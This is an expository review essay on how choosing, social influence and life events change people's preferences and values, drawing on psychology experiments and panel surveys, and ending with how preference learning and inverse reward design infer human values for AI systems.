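Suppose 100 people hurriedly rate a Monet poster and a Chagall poster 6 each. With more care, half of them would rate the Monet 7 and the Chagall 5, and the other half would do the reverse. Each person chooses the poster she really prefers, then rates both again, this time accurately.

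| People | First ratings (Monet, Chagall) | Choice | Second ratings (Monet, Chagall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6, 6 | Monet | 7, 5 |
| 50 | 6, 6 | Chagall | 5, 7 |

Each poster's average rating is 6 both times. But a researcher who sorts the ratings by choice will find that the chosen poster's rating rose by a point and the rejected poster's fell by a point, although nobody's preferences changed. Even if some people choose carelessly, so that only three-quarters pick the poster they prefer, the gap between the chosen and rejected posters still grows by 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 point on average.

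The same mistake can affect experiments that measure a second choice. In one, four-year-olds picked one sticker (A) over another (B) that they had rated equally. They then chose between B and a third sticker with the same rating (C), and took B only 37 per cent of the time. The experimenters compared this with 50 per cent and concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less. But if a child prefers A to B, only three rankings are possible: ABC, ACB and CAB. C ranks above B in two of them, so children with fixed preferences should take B about a third of the time.

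Brehm's gift group doesn't solve the problem, because those women made no choice that could reveal their preferences. He also left out 48 women who chose the product they had rated lower. He argued that this made no difference because their ratings had, if anything, shifted in the direction his theory predicted. But fixed preferences would also produce that shift, because a woman who picks the lower-rated product probably liked it better all along.

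Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), found that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, but that a more limited version holds. The practical objection does not depend on the theorem. Izuma and Murayama, in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (2013), simulated people whose preferences never changed, and the simulated ratings still spread apart, more after difficult choices than after easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts.

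### Experiments that remove the artefact

Chen and Risen's own solution was to vary when participants chose. Everyone ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking and half after it. A choice made after both rankings still reveals preferences, but it cannot have influenced the rankings. In the first study, with 80 people, the two prints moved apart by 2.20 places among those who chose before the second ranking and by 1.75 among those who chose after it, but the difference was not significant. In the second, Chen and Risen told 100 people that they would definitely receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 and 0.94 places respectively, and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

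Other experiments have used choices that cannot reveal any preference. Izuma and Murayama describe one by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed past too quickly to read, but the screen had shown nonsense. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but *I Choose, Therefore I Like* notes that this did not happen when they believed a computer had made the choice. In *When Flexibility Is Stable*, people chose between odours before smelling them, and their choices still affected how pleasant they found the odours.

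In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that had removed the artefact, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no evidence that selective publication explained it. An earlier meta-analysis, mostly of studies that had not removed the artefact, put the effect at 0.61. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences, though by less than psychologists used to think.

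Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, did not find the effect when they tested it with lotteries that paid real money. They first offered each participant a lottery alongside one that was obviously better or obviously worse, so that they could control whether she took it. She then chose between that lottery and a new one, where neither was obviously better. Having taken the lottery before made her no more likely to take it again. This counts against the idea that merely picking something makes people like it. But participants gave up nothing attractive in the first choice and learned nothing from it about their tastes, so the result is compatible with theories in which choices change preferences through sacrifice or through learning about oneself.

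### Defending answers they never gave

The preferences in most of these experiments are trivial. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a technique from stage magic to test moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements, including one that governments should not monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, a lightly glued slip of paper came off and stuck to the back of the clipboard. When they turned back to discuss their answers, two statements had been reversed but the ratings beside them were the same, so someone who had firmly opposed surveillance now appeared to have firmly supported it.

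Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued coherently for it. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. Even when people had given the most extreme rating on the scale, they missed the reversal nearly a third of the time. Embarrassment probably explains only a few of the cases, because participants could easily have said they had misread the question, as many who corrected an answer did.

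*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, in which a tablet moved some of the participants' answers on Swedish political issues to the other side of the scale. One issue was whether the state should take over schools from local authorities. The researchers randomly assigned participants either just to confirm their answers or to explain them as well. In the first experiment, participants corrected only half of the answers that had been moved. Because people can defend an answer briefly without believing it, the researchers also asked participants for their opinions again.

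Both groups' opinions had shifted when they rated the issues again a few minutes later, and the shift was still there after about a week. It was considerably larger among those who had given explanations. People with weak opinions may be more likely both to accept a false answer and to answer differently the next time, but this doesn't explain why giving reasons made such a difference.

It is unclear how long such changes can last. Strandberg and colleagues told participants the truth after the final questionnaire, so they could not track the shift after that. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, which used pictures of faces, no effect on the ratings remained after two weeks. Sharot and colleagues reported that ordinary choices still affected preferences three years later. Izuma and Murayama doubt this, partly because the study did not report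 a significant difference from the control choices at three years.

### Why acting might change a preference

People may infer what they like from what they do. Alós-Ferrer and Granic give the example of a shopper who isn't sure whether she likes a shampoo but remembers buying it before, and concludes that she must have had a good reason. This inference can be Bayesian. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she likes the shampoo, and that she would have bought it 60 per cent of the time if she did and 20 per cent if she didn't. Remembering the purchase raises her estimate to 75 per cent. If she also remembers that it was on sale, and thinks the sale would have raised the 20 per cent figure to 50 per cent, her estimate rises only to about 55 per cent.

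This explanation treats actions as evidence of values a person already had, much as Wentworth and Lorell treat feelings. It also makes participants' responses in choice blindness studies look fairly reasonable, because they drew a sensible conclusion from false information about what they had chosen. But a Bayesian who remembers exactly why she chose something should learn nothing more from having chosen it. The inference makes sense only if she has forgotten her reasons or never had access to them.

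According to dissonance theory, which requires no inference, the shopper decides she likes the shampoo because she doesn't want to feel she wasted her money. In a 1974 experiment, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave people a harmless pill and had them write an essay against their own opinion. Writers normally moved towards the view they had defended, but those who thought the pill was making them tense did not. They had apparently blamed their discomfort on the pill and so had no need to change their opinion. This is hard to explain if the writers were only inferring their opinions from what they had written.

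Cushman offers a third explanation in his 2020 article *Rationalization is rational*. Habits, instincts and social norms make people act without calculating what would serve their goals. The resulting behaviour is often sensible anyway, because experience, evolution or culture has shaped it. When someone asks herself why she acted, she constructs the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and then adopts them. Her account of what caused the act is false, but adopting it lets her reason with information that was hidden in a habit.

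Suppose a boy who used to get hugs for owning up still does so out of habit after the hugs have stopped. If he concludes that he cares about honesty, he can apply that concern years later when he files a tax return, where he has no habit to follow. This could explain how rewards lead a person to value something for its own sake. The weakness of Cushman's proposal is that habits and norms can also mislead people. A girl who has learned to keep away from the family next door may conclude that they are dangerous, and then find new ways to act on that belief.

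These explanations can all be true, even of the same case. Sharot's participants had no reason to draw conclusions about themselves from a computer's choice or to feel uncomfortable about it. To separate inference from dissonance, experimenters can vary how much an act reveals and how uncomfortable it is. Cushman's theory is mainly about the purpose of rationalizing, so it is compatible with either process, but it suggests that people should benefit more from explaining a good habit than a useless one. Experimenters could test this by training people in one useful habit and one useless one, asking half of them to explain both, and seeing which goals each group pursues in new situations.

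However, explaining their own choices is probably not the only way people come to prefer what they chose. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports experiments on choice-induced preference in 189 infants too young to speak, who presumably don't construct reasons for what they do.

### Choosing an experience that will change you

People sometimes make choices they know will change what they care about, such as having a first child. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot make such choices rationally in the usual way.

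To calculate the expected utility of having a child, a woman has to judge how good life as a parent would be for her. Paul argues that she cannot know this beforehand, because she can learn what it is like only by having a child. Having the child may also change her preferences. Suppose she now gives a life without children a utility of 6 and life as a parent 3, but would give life as a parent 9 if she became one. She should remain childless by her present preferences, but have the child by those she would have as a parent. The expected utility formula does not determine which set to use. Paul suggests that she could instead ask whether she wants to discover what life as a parent is like and who she would become.

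The obvious reply is that she doesn't need to know what parenthood feels like if other people can give her good evidence of how satisfied similar people are with it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that she can also combine the utilities of her present and future selves in a weighted average. If her later self has weight w, life as a parent is worth 3(1 − w) + 9w = 3 + 6w. A life without children would leave her preferences unchanged, so it is worth 6 whatever the weight. She should therefore have the child if w is more than one half.

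This reply largely answers Paul's point about ignorance, though the woman may not resemble the average parent. Paul also objects that someone who decides by statistics sets aside her own point of view on her life. The problem of changing preferences is harder, because the answer depends entirely on w and the calculation assumes that the two selves' utilities are on the same scale. Paul has therefore shown that the standard theory needs to be supplemented before anyone can use it to choose rationally here, though not that a rational choice is impossible.

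### Learning to love music

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people seldom acquire major values in a single decision. In her example, a student who doesn't yet enjoy classical music takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love it. She suspects that the music has a value she is missing, and she needs the class because she can't yet say what that value is.

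Callard calls this *aspiration*, and distinguishes it from ambition, in which a person pursues something she already fully values, such as money. The aspiring student acts on *proleptic* reasons, Callard's term for reasons that anticipate a better one she expects to have later. She may keep listening because she admires her teacher or wants a good grade, but she knows that these are poor reasons to listen to a symphony. As she learns to hear a theme return in another key, she begins to understand what she was looking for and relies less on the grade. A machine that played her only what she already liked would impede this learning.

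Defenders of fixed preferences can reply that the student, like Stigler and Becker's music lover, is only learning a skill that will bring her enjoyment. Callard can answer that a student who wanted only enjoyment should be just as happy to learn to enjoy something easier. This student treats her boredom as a sign that she has not yet understood the music. But she may persist mainly because she trusts her teacher, and trust can be misplaced. A recruit to a cult also senses a value that she cannot yet describe, treats her doubts as her own failing, and may later be grateful that she persisted, but her gratitude doesn't show that her reasons were good. To tell the two cases apart, Callard has to assume that music is worth loving.

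Dissonance makes this problem worse. Chen and Risen mention experiments in which people who went through a severe initiation to join a group liked the group more than those whose initiation was mild. Everyone agreed to the initiation, so the artefact in Brehm's experiment does not arise. The student might come to love the symphony partly because she worked hard at it. Hearing it repeatedly would probably help too, since people tend to like things more as they become familiar.

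Direct evidence that people become what they aspire to be is thin. In 2021, Mirjam Stieger and her co-workers published a randomised trial of a smartphone app with 1,523 adults who wanted to change a personality trait, such as conscientiousness. Over three months, people using the app reported more change in the direction they wanted than people on a waiting list. Friends and relatives also noticed the change in participants who wanted more of a trait, but not reliably in those who wanted less. The changes were still there three months later. But someone who sets out to be more conscientious usually knows what is good about it, so in Callard's terms this is closer to ambition than to aspiration.

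Asking only devoted concertgoers how they came to love music would make success look more common than it is, because it leaves out everyone who took a music class and gave up. Researchers would have to follow a whole class from the start, including students who were only there for the grade. If those students came to love music as often as the students who aspired to, hearing the music would explain the change better than aspiration would.

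## Upbringing, social influence and change in adulthood

Following people over time is also the best way to find out how much adults' values change. If most adults' values hardly change, a proposed mechanism that would keep revising them throughout life is either wrong or seldom at work. Most of the evidence comes from panel surveys, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions every year or two.

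### Lasting change or passing fluctuation

Suppose a survey asks a woman how much the government should do to reduce income differences, on a scale from 1 to 7. She answers 2, and two years later she answers 5. She may have changed her mind, or one of the answers may reflect a passing mood. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, show how a third answer helps to tell these apart. They compare two models:

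Active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Settled dispositions: yₜ = U + vₜ

Here yₜ is her answer at time t, vₜ is whatever influences her at that time, and U is a tendency she formed before the survey began. Under active updating, each influence moves the starting point for her next answer, whereas under settled dispositions its effect disappears and she returns to U. Neither model specifies a psychological mechanism, so Bayesian learning, imitation and habit would all count as active updating if their effects lasted.

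Active updating predicts a third answer of 5, because her latest answer already includes everything that has changed her mind. The settled dispositions model predicts 3.5, because the best estimate of U is the average of her two answers. Kiley and Vaisey combine the models in one equation:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

In this equation α is a constant, not a learning rate, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The second answer has weight φ and the first has weight 1 − φ. φ is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and approaches 1 if people update. If α is 0 and β is 1, the prediction for this woman is 2 + 3φ.

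Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 items from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of adults between 2006 and 2014, each group three times over four years. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the items. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6, which would put the woman's third answer between 3.5 and 3.8.

One item asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had slipped in one interview or the other, about half, or 129, would have given the second answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, show evidence of lasting change. This is probably too low. If everyone who really changed kept the new answer and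 half of those who slipped repeated theirs, 220 people must have slipped and 37 changed, which is still less than 2 per cent of the sample.

The exceptions included changes in party membership and churchgoing, which tended to last. All six items on gay rights also showed some lasting change, at a time when the issue was prominent and leading Democrats came out in favour of gay marriage. Public opinion on marijuana shifted considerably in those years too, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak signs that individuals had changed their minds, so most of the shift probably came from younger generations replacing older ones.

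However, random errors in people's answers push φ towards 0.5, so a low φ does not prove that people stay the same. Suppose people's true attitudes have a variance of 1 at the first interview. Between interviews, each person's attitude takes a random, permanent step with a variance of 0.1, and each answer includes random error with a variance of 0.5. Everybody keeps updating, typically by about a third of a standard deviation every two years, yet φ is only about 0.57. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge this bias and note that their method also misses any shift that moves everybody equally, because α absorbs it.

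*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) uses the pattern of all three answers to test whether people update or have settled dispositions. If people update, the second answer should seldom be the odd one out, because it lies between the other two in time. If they have settled dispositions, each answer is equally likely to be the odd one out. Testing the same 183 items separately in each group gave 536 comparisons. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of them and active updating in 16 per cent, while the rest were inconclusive. Only reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home favoured updating in all three groups. Gun ownership is a useful check on the method, since a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it.

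### Longer surveys and life events

Four years may be too short for people to change much. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, analysed 428 items from six long-running panels in five countries. In his model, each person's attitude has its own starting level and constant rate of change. According to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, this model fitted best for 297 items, the settled dispositions model for 112, and the active updating model for none.

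Lersch concluded that people do change lastingly over their lives, but the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. This could mean that nearly everyone shifted very slightly, or that 7 people in 100 moved by a full standard deviation and the rest did not change.

Edelmann and colleagues argue that asking whether people change at all is the wrong question, since a large enough survey will nearly always detect something. They ask instead how much change matters compared with the differences between people:

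ω = V(C) / (V(C) + V(D))

V(C) is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting change during the survey, and V(D) is the share that comes from stable differences between people. If stable differences account for 60 per cent of the variation and lasting change for 6 per cent, ω is 6/66, or about 9 per cent. The remaining 34 per cent is error and passing fluctuation, which ω leaves out. Across 609 items, the median ω was 9.4 per cent and the highest was 26 per cent. Lasting change mattered most for items such as life satisfaction and confidence in particular leaders, and least for items such as religious identity and views on gender roles.

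V(D) includes everything that happened to people before their first interview, so these figures do not show that childhood accounts for the other nine-tenths. If a woman became a Catholic at forty and joined the survey at sixty, her conversion counts as a stable difference.

Lersch attributes lasting change to new roles and surroundings, though Edelmann and colleagues note that he did not measure these directly. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) directly examines six such changes: marriage, the end of a marriage, a first child, a first job, unemployment and retirement. Keskintürk used surveys from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to compare people who had gone through an event with similar people who had not, on 40 measures of political attitudes. The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

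The main exceptions came after people started their first job. They trusted others less, and their views on immigration moved by 0.08 to 0.10 on both measures, usually in a conservative direction. On one of these measures, whether foreigners should have the same chances as citizens, the views of people with little or moderate interest in politics changed considerably, while those of people with a strong interest did not change.

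These are average effects, so they would miss changes that cancel out. If fatherhood made one man more conservative and another less conservative by the same amount, the average effect would be zero. Keskintürk's results therefore rule out a general tendency for such events to push people's politics in one direction, but not the possibility that the events changed particular people.

### Values rather than attitudes

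Most of these items measure attitudes, which can change independently of values. A man who cares about the poor may turn against a welfare programme after learning that the money doesn't reach them. Or he may stop caring about the poor but still support the programme because his party does.

Psychologists who study values directly mostly use Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten broad values in a circle: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Neighbouring values are compatible, and those on opposite sides conflict. For example, someone who seeks power over others will find it hard to pursue benevolence at the same time.

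Older people tend to give more weight to tradition, security and the welfare of others, and less to excitement and status. But as *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* points out, a survey taken at a single time cannot separate the effects of age from those of generation. A seventy-year-old may value tradition because she has grown older or because she grew up when most people valued it.

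Studies that follow the same people over time are much rarer. Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer (2019), in *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, searched for all such studies that used Schwartz's values and found 19 publications covering 25 samples of adults. Later researchers have cited their review as evidence that adults' values can change, but also that they rarely do. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports that most of these studies lasted between three months and three years and used whichever participants were easy to recruit.

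Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used much longer records in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*. They studied 1,209 highly educated German peace activists and checked the results against a representative sample of Germans. In both groups, values kept developing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life. This agrees with Lersch's findings on attitudes, so adult change is probably small for values as well as for political opinions.

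When one value does change, others seem to change with it. *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) reports four longitudinal studies in different countries and settings. When one value became more important to people, compatible values rose slightly and conflicting ones fell. Someone who came to care more about achievement would tend to care more about power and less about benevolence.

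Some of this may come from the scoring. Researchers often measure each value relative to a person's average rating, so if one score rises, others have to fall. But the arithmetic does not determine which ones fall, so it cannot explain why the losses are concentrated on the conflicting side of the circle. Coherence theories predict this pattern, but limited time would also produce it. A woman who works every weekend to win a promotion sees less of her friends and may come to think less about them.

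### Routes to a new value

Bardi and Goodwin (2011), in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, propose that people's values can change automatically or through deliberate effort. They identify five processes that make change more likely. The table applies them to a hypothetical nurse who starts work on a hospital ward and comes to care more about security.

| Process | What might happen to the nurse | Related mechanism |
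|---|---|---|
| Priming | Notices about infection keep bringing safety to mind | Salience |
| Adaptation | Careful work goes well and careless work goes badly | Learning from outcomes |
| Identification | She admires a cautious senior nurse and wants to be like her | Attachment to others |
| Consistency maintenance | She sees that she acts cautiously and adjusts her values to match | Coherence, dissonance |
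| Direct persuasion | A colleague convinces her that caution matters | Argument |

The list covers most of the mechanisms that psychologists have proposed, and Bardi and Goodwin add that culture affects how each one works. But all five processes are common. Most adults see reminders, start new jobs, admire people and hear arguments, so the list doesn't explain why their values change so little.

Social influence often changes what people do without changing what they care about. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged the length of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. They agreed with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers in private. Many had apparently gone along with the group without believing it. People who conform in this way should return to their own view once the group has gone,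 as the settled dispositions model predicts.

Copying can go deeper when the learner admires the person she copies or has no view of her own yet, and both are more common in childhood. In the model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, a child adopts the values of the people she loves, who may be nearly the only people she knows.

Approval and blame can also work as reward and punishment. William Brady and three co-authors tested this in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later, as reinforcement learning predicts. Two experiments with 240 people in total gave similar results. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, users responded less to this feedback and seemed to follow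 the local norm instead.

The study measured what people wrote, not how angry they were or what they valued. Just as the boy who confessed to breaking a jug learned that honesty earned him a hug, a user might learn that outrage earns likes, and stop expressing it when the likes stop. But she might also read her own tweets and conclude that she cares deeply about the issue, as people inferred their views from defending answers they had never given.

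If approval sustains a change, the change should last longest where the approval continues. The American panels give some support to this. In Vaisey and Kiley's analysis, active updating fitted better in 50 per cent of comparisons for religious behaviour and 41 per cent for social behaviour, compared with 16 per cent overall. Somebody who starts going to church meets people who expect to see her there next Sunday. If she privately becomes a little more liberal, other people may not notice, so their approval can't sustain the change. This explanation suits behaviour better than values, though, because she may keep going to church for the company even if her values haven't changed.

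### Conversations that last

Field experiments show that strangers can sometimes change adults' attitudes for months. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported an experiment with 501 voters in Miami. Canvassers talked with some of the voters for about ten minutes, asking them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different and to consider whether this helped them understand what transgender people go through. They talked with the other voters about recycling. The first group was less prejudiced against transgender people afterwards, and the difference was still there three months later.

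Kalla and Broockman then tested which part of the conversation mattered. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters. In the first, which was about unauthorised immigrants, canvassers who only gave arguments had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging what the voters said, hostility towards immigrants fell by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months.

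This result is hard to explain if people change their minds simply by learning facts, because voters in both groups heard the arguments. A defender of that view can answer that stories also contain information, and that people are more likely to believe a visitor who has listened to them. The stories may also have connected a new group with something the voters already cared about, such as not being humiliated, which would resemble the moral piggybacking in the studies of eating meat. Conversation may also have helped the argument that led philosophy students to buy less meat.

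The experiments are compatible with the panel surveys. Few people ever have a doorstep conversation like this, so even a permanent effect would hardly show up in a national sample. If the effect instead faded after a year, a survey repeated every two years would record it as a fluctuation or miss it completely. The panels could likewise miss the laboratory effects of moral outcomes, which researchers have followed for only hours.

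### Which models predict too much change

Many sociologists and political scientists think people develop their outlook during a *formative period* in youth and keep it afterwards. Kiley and Vaisey found some evidence for this. Of the 108 survey items that showed any lasting change, 22 showed a fairly consistent difference by age, and on most of these the young changed more. For general political views and trust in other people, all signs of updating disappeared after age 30. On abortion, gender and race, many views seemed to have settled before age 18, when people could first take part in the survey.

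This pattern helps to choose between two models of how people learn from experience. In the first, the learning rate is constant, as in the temporal-difference rule, and age makes no difference. If the rate is 0.1, twenty experiences that all point to a new estimate move a person 88 per cent of the way towards it, whether she is 15 or 60. In the second, a person averages all the relevant experiences she has had, which is roughly what a Bayesian does when estimating something she assumes is constant. Twenty new experiences would then move a girl with 20 earlier ones halfway to the new estimate, but would move her grandmother, with 200 earlier ones, only 9 per cent of the way.

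Averaging therefore produces a formative period without any special stage of development. On this account, change slows as people gain experience of an issue, rather than as they age. This might also explain why older people changed more than younger ones on eight items. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people have little reason to consider before middle age.

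A constant learning rate predicts too much change unless adults' experiences stay much the same. To some extent they do, because adults can choose friends, jobs and newspapers that suit them. But events such as divorce and unemployment should disrupt this stability, and Keskintürk found that they hardly changed people's politics on average. Theories in which people keep adopting the values of those around them have a similar problem. Vaisey and Kiley conclude that if a change of social circle does lastingly alter people's attitudes, it does so too rarely to detect on most issues. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model could allow for this if parents and childhood friends kept most of their influence on people's values.

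Theories that people revise their views in response to new information also struggle to explain how little adults change. Between 2006 and 2014, Americans lived through a financial crisis and a long dispute over the government's role in health care. Yet when Edelmann and colleagues looked at answers on whether the government should do more or leave more to private business, lasting change accounted for less than 1 per cent of the systematic variation. To explain this, such theories must assume either that people learned almost nothing relevant or that they already held their views so firmly that new evidence made little difference. This stability gives some support to the view that preferences are fixed, but its defenders still have to explain where those preferences came from and why people sometimes abandon them.

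Averaging explains slow drift better than sudden change. Dietrich and List's businessman turned to charity after one plane crash, but averaging would require an implausibly large number of ordinary experiences to change him that much. Their own model allows for both stability and change. A person's fixed scores act as her baseline, and she returns to it when a feature loses its salience, as the student did when she ate burgers during her exams. If the feature stays salient, the change lasts. Kiley and Vaisey think so many adults revised their views on gay rights because the subject was prominent, and it stays salient for a parent whose daughter comes out.

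Reflective equilibrium can produce a similar pattern for a different reason. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, a person can get stuck with her current principles and judgments. Small pressures then have no effect, but a large enough one may move her to a new position that is equally hard to leave.

These accounts give different explanations for the average change of 0.07 standard deviations in ten years that Lersch found. If adults average their experiences, most of them should have drifted a little. If they change mainly when something becomes salient or their commitments no longer fit together, a few people should have changed a great deal and the rest not at all. The straight lines Lersch fitted are poorly suited to showing which is true, because someone who changed completely in one year can have the same slope as someone who drifted steadily for ten.

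## Preference learning and inverse reward design

The standard methods for inferring what people want assume that their values are fixed. An AI system that makes this assumption may serve most people well most of the time, because most adults' values change little in any one year. The methods also need a list of the features that matter, and they assume that people choose what they prefer, apart from random errors.

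### Learning from comparisons

In *preference learning*, a system estimates a utility function from people's choices between pairs of options. The usual comparison model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, makes the probability of choosing A over B depend only on the gap between their utilities:

P(A over B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

When two options have equal utility, the probability of choosing either is 50 per cent. A utility gap of 1 raises the probability of choosing the higher-utility option to 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used the same rule for the adults in their model, and it takes this form when there are two options and β is 1. The system infers the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. If someone picks A over B 88 times in 100, the best estimate of the gap is about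 2.

Developers use preference learning to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, to these comparisons. They then adjust the language model to raise the average score of its answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes such a score as a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for a true reward that is often hard to specify. The premise is that answers that score higher on a good proxy will also be better by the true reward.

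*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses Bayesian updating to estimate how probable each candidate reward function is, because a single best-fitting function does not show how strongly the comparisons support it. If many very different candidates remain probable, the comparisons are not enough to determine what people want.

### Pooling choices from before and after a change

Suppose the canteen's ordering system has recorded the student's choices. In the example used for Dietrich and List's model, she preferred meat by 2 points while only taste was salient, and lentils by 1 point once suffering was salient too. Under the comparison model, she would choose meat 88 per cent of the time before the change and 27 per cent after it. If half the recorded choices come from each period, she chose meat 57.5 per cent of the time overall, and the best-fitting gap between meat and lentils is ln(0.575 / 0.425),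 or about 0.3 points in favour of meat.

The system would infer that she slightly prefers meat, which was never true. More data of the same kind would only strengthen this conclusion. After 10,000 choices, a Bayesian version of the model would assign a 95 per cent probability to the gap being between 0.26 and 0.34, because it considers only gaps that never change. The error grows if most of the record is old. If nine-tenths of the choices came from before the change, the estimate would be 1.5 points in favour of meat, although she now prefers lentils.

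The same arithmetic applies if half the people who compare a language model's answers have a gap of 2 and the other half a gap of −1. The reward model's gap of 0.3 then matches nobody's preferences, though it might be a reasonable compromise. It is harder to see why the student's lunch today should be a compromise between her current preferences and those she had last year.

### A reward function as evidence

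Designers also write reward functions by hand, and these often go wrong in situations the designers did not foresee. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she wrote it for.

In an example from "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She writes a proxy reward that works well on lawns and dirt paths. The robot later comes across lava, which she had not thought of. The proxy gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that takes the proxy literally may drive into it.

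The method, *inverse reward design*, assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in training, judged by what she really wants. The reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, here the number of cells of each terrain that the robot crosses. If w stands for the true weights, the likelihood of the proxy is

P(proxy | w) = exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

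where φ lists how many cells of each terrain the robot crosses on average in training when it follows this proxy. The product w·φ multiplies each number by its true weight and adds up the results. As before, a higher β means fewer mistakes, in this case by the designer. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the true weights, up to a constant:

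P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

Suppose the training map offers a route over six dirt cells and a shortcut over four grass cells. Alice can write a proxy that sends the robot along the dirt or one that sends it over the grass. Each dirt cell is worth −1 to her, and the robot assigns equal probability to a grass cell being worth −2 or −1. If grass is worth −2, the dirt route totals −6 and the grass route −8. With β at 1, she would write the dirt proxy 88 per cent of the time. If grass is worth −1, the grass route totals −4, and she would write the dirt proxy just 12 per cent of the time. When the robot receives the dirt proxy, it should therefore raise the probability that grass is worth −2 from 50 to 88 per cent.

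Neither route crosses lava, so the weight for lava is multiplied by zero in φ and in every term of Z(w). It therefore has no effect on the likelihood, and receiving the proxy should not change what the robot believes about lava.

Suppose an agent assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. It must choose between a short route over three dirt cells and one lava cell, and a longer route over seven dirt cells.

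| Weight for lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −7 |
| 0 | −3 | −7 |
| +10 | +7 | −7 |
| Average | −3 | −7 |
| Worst case | −13 | −7 |

A robot that maximises expected reward compares the averages and drives through the lava, even when it knows that it is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the long one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a system learns from a demonstration that leaves the reward of one cell unknown. When the system used average rewards, it valued crossing that cell at 8.0 and going round it at 5.2, so it crossed. When it subtracted two standard deviations from each average, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and it went round.

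A cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In the table, Alice loses 14 points when the robot goes round if the weight turns out to be +10. A worst-case planner also needs a baseline, because its choice can change if the designer merely measures the features from a different zero point. In preliminary trials, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when the robot compared each route with its average behaviour in training.

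### Tests and later versions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps included 5 per cent lava. In one version, the robot could detect lava, but the proxy's weight for it was arbitrary. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In the hardest versions, the robot had no direct indicator of lava. Each kind of terrain produced its own pattern of 50 numbers, and the simulated designer had derived the proxy using only examples of the other terrains.

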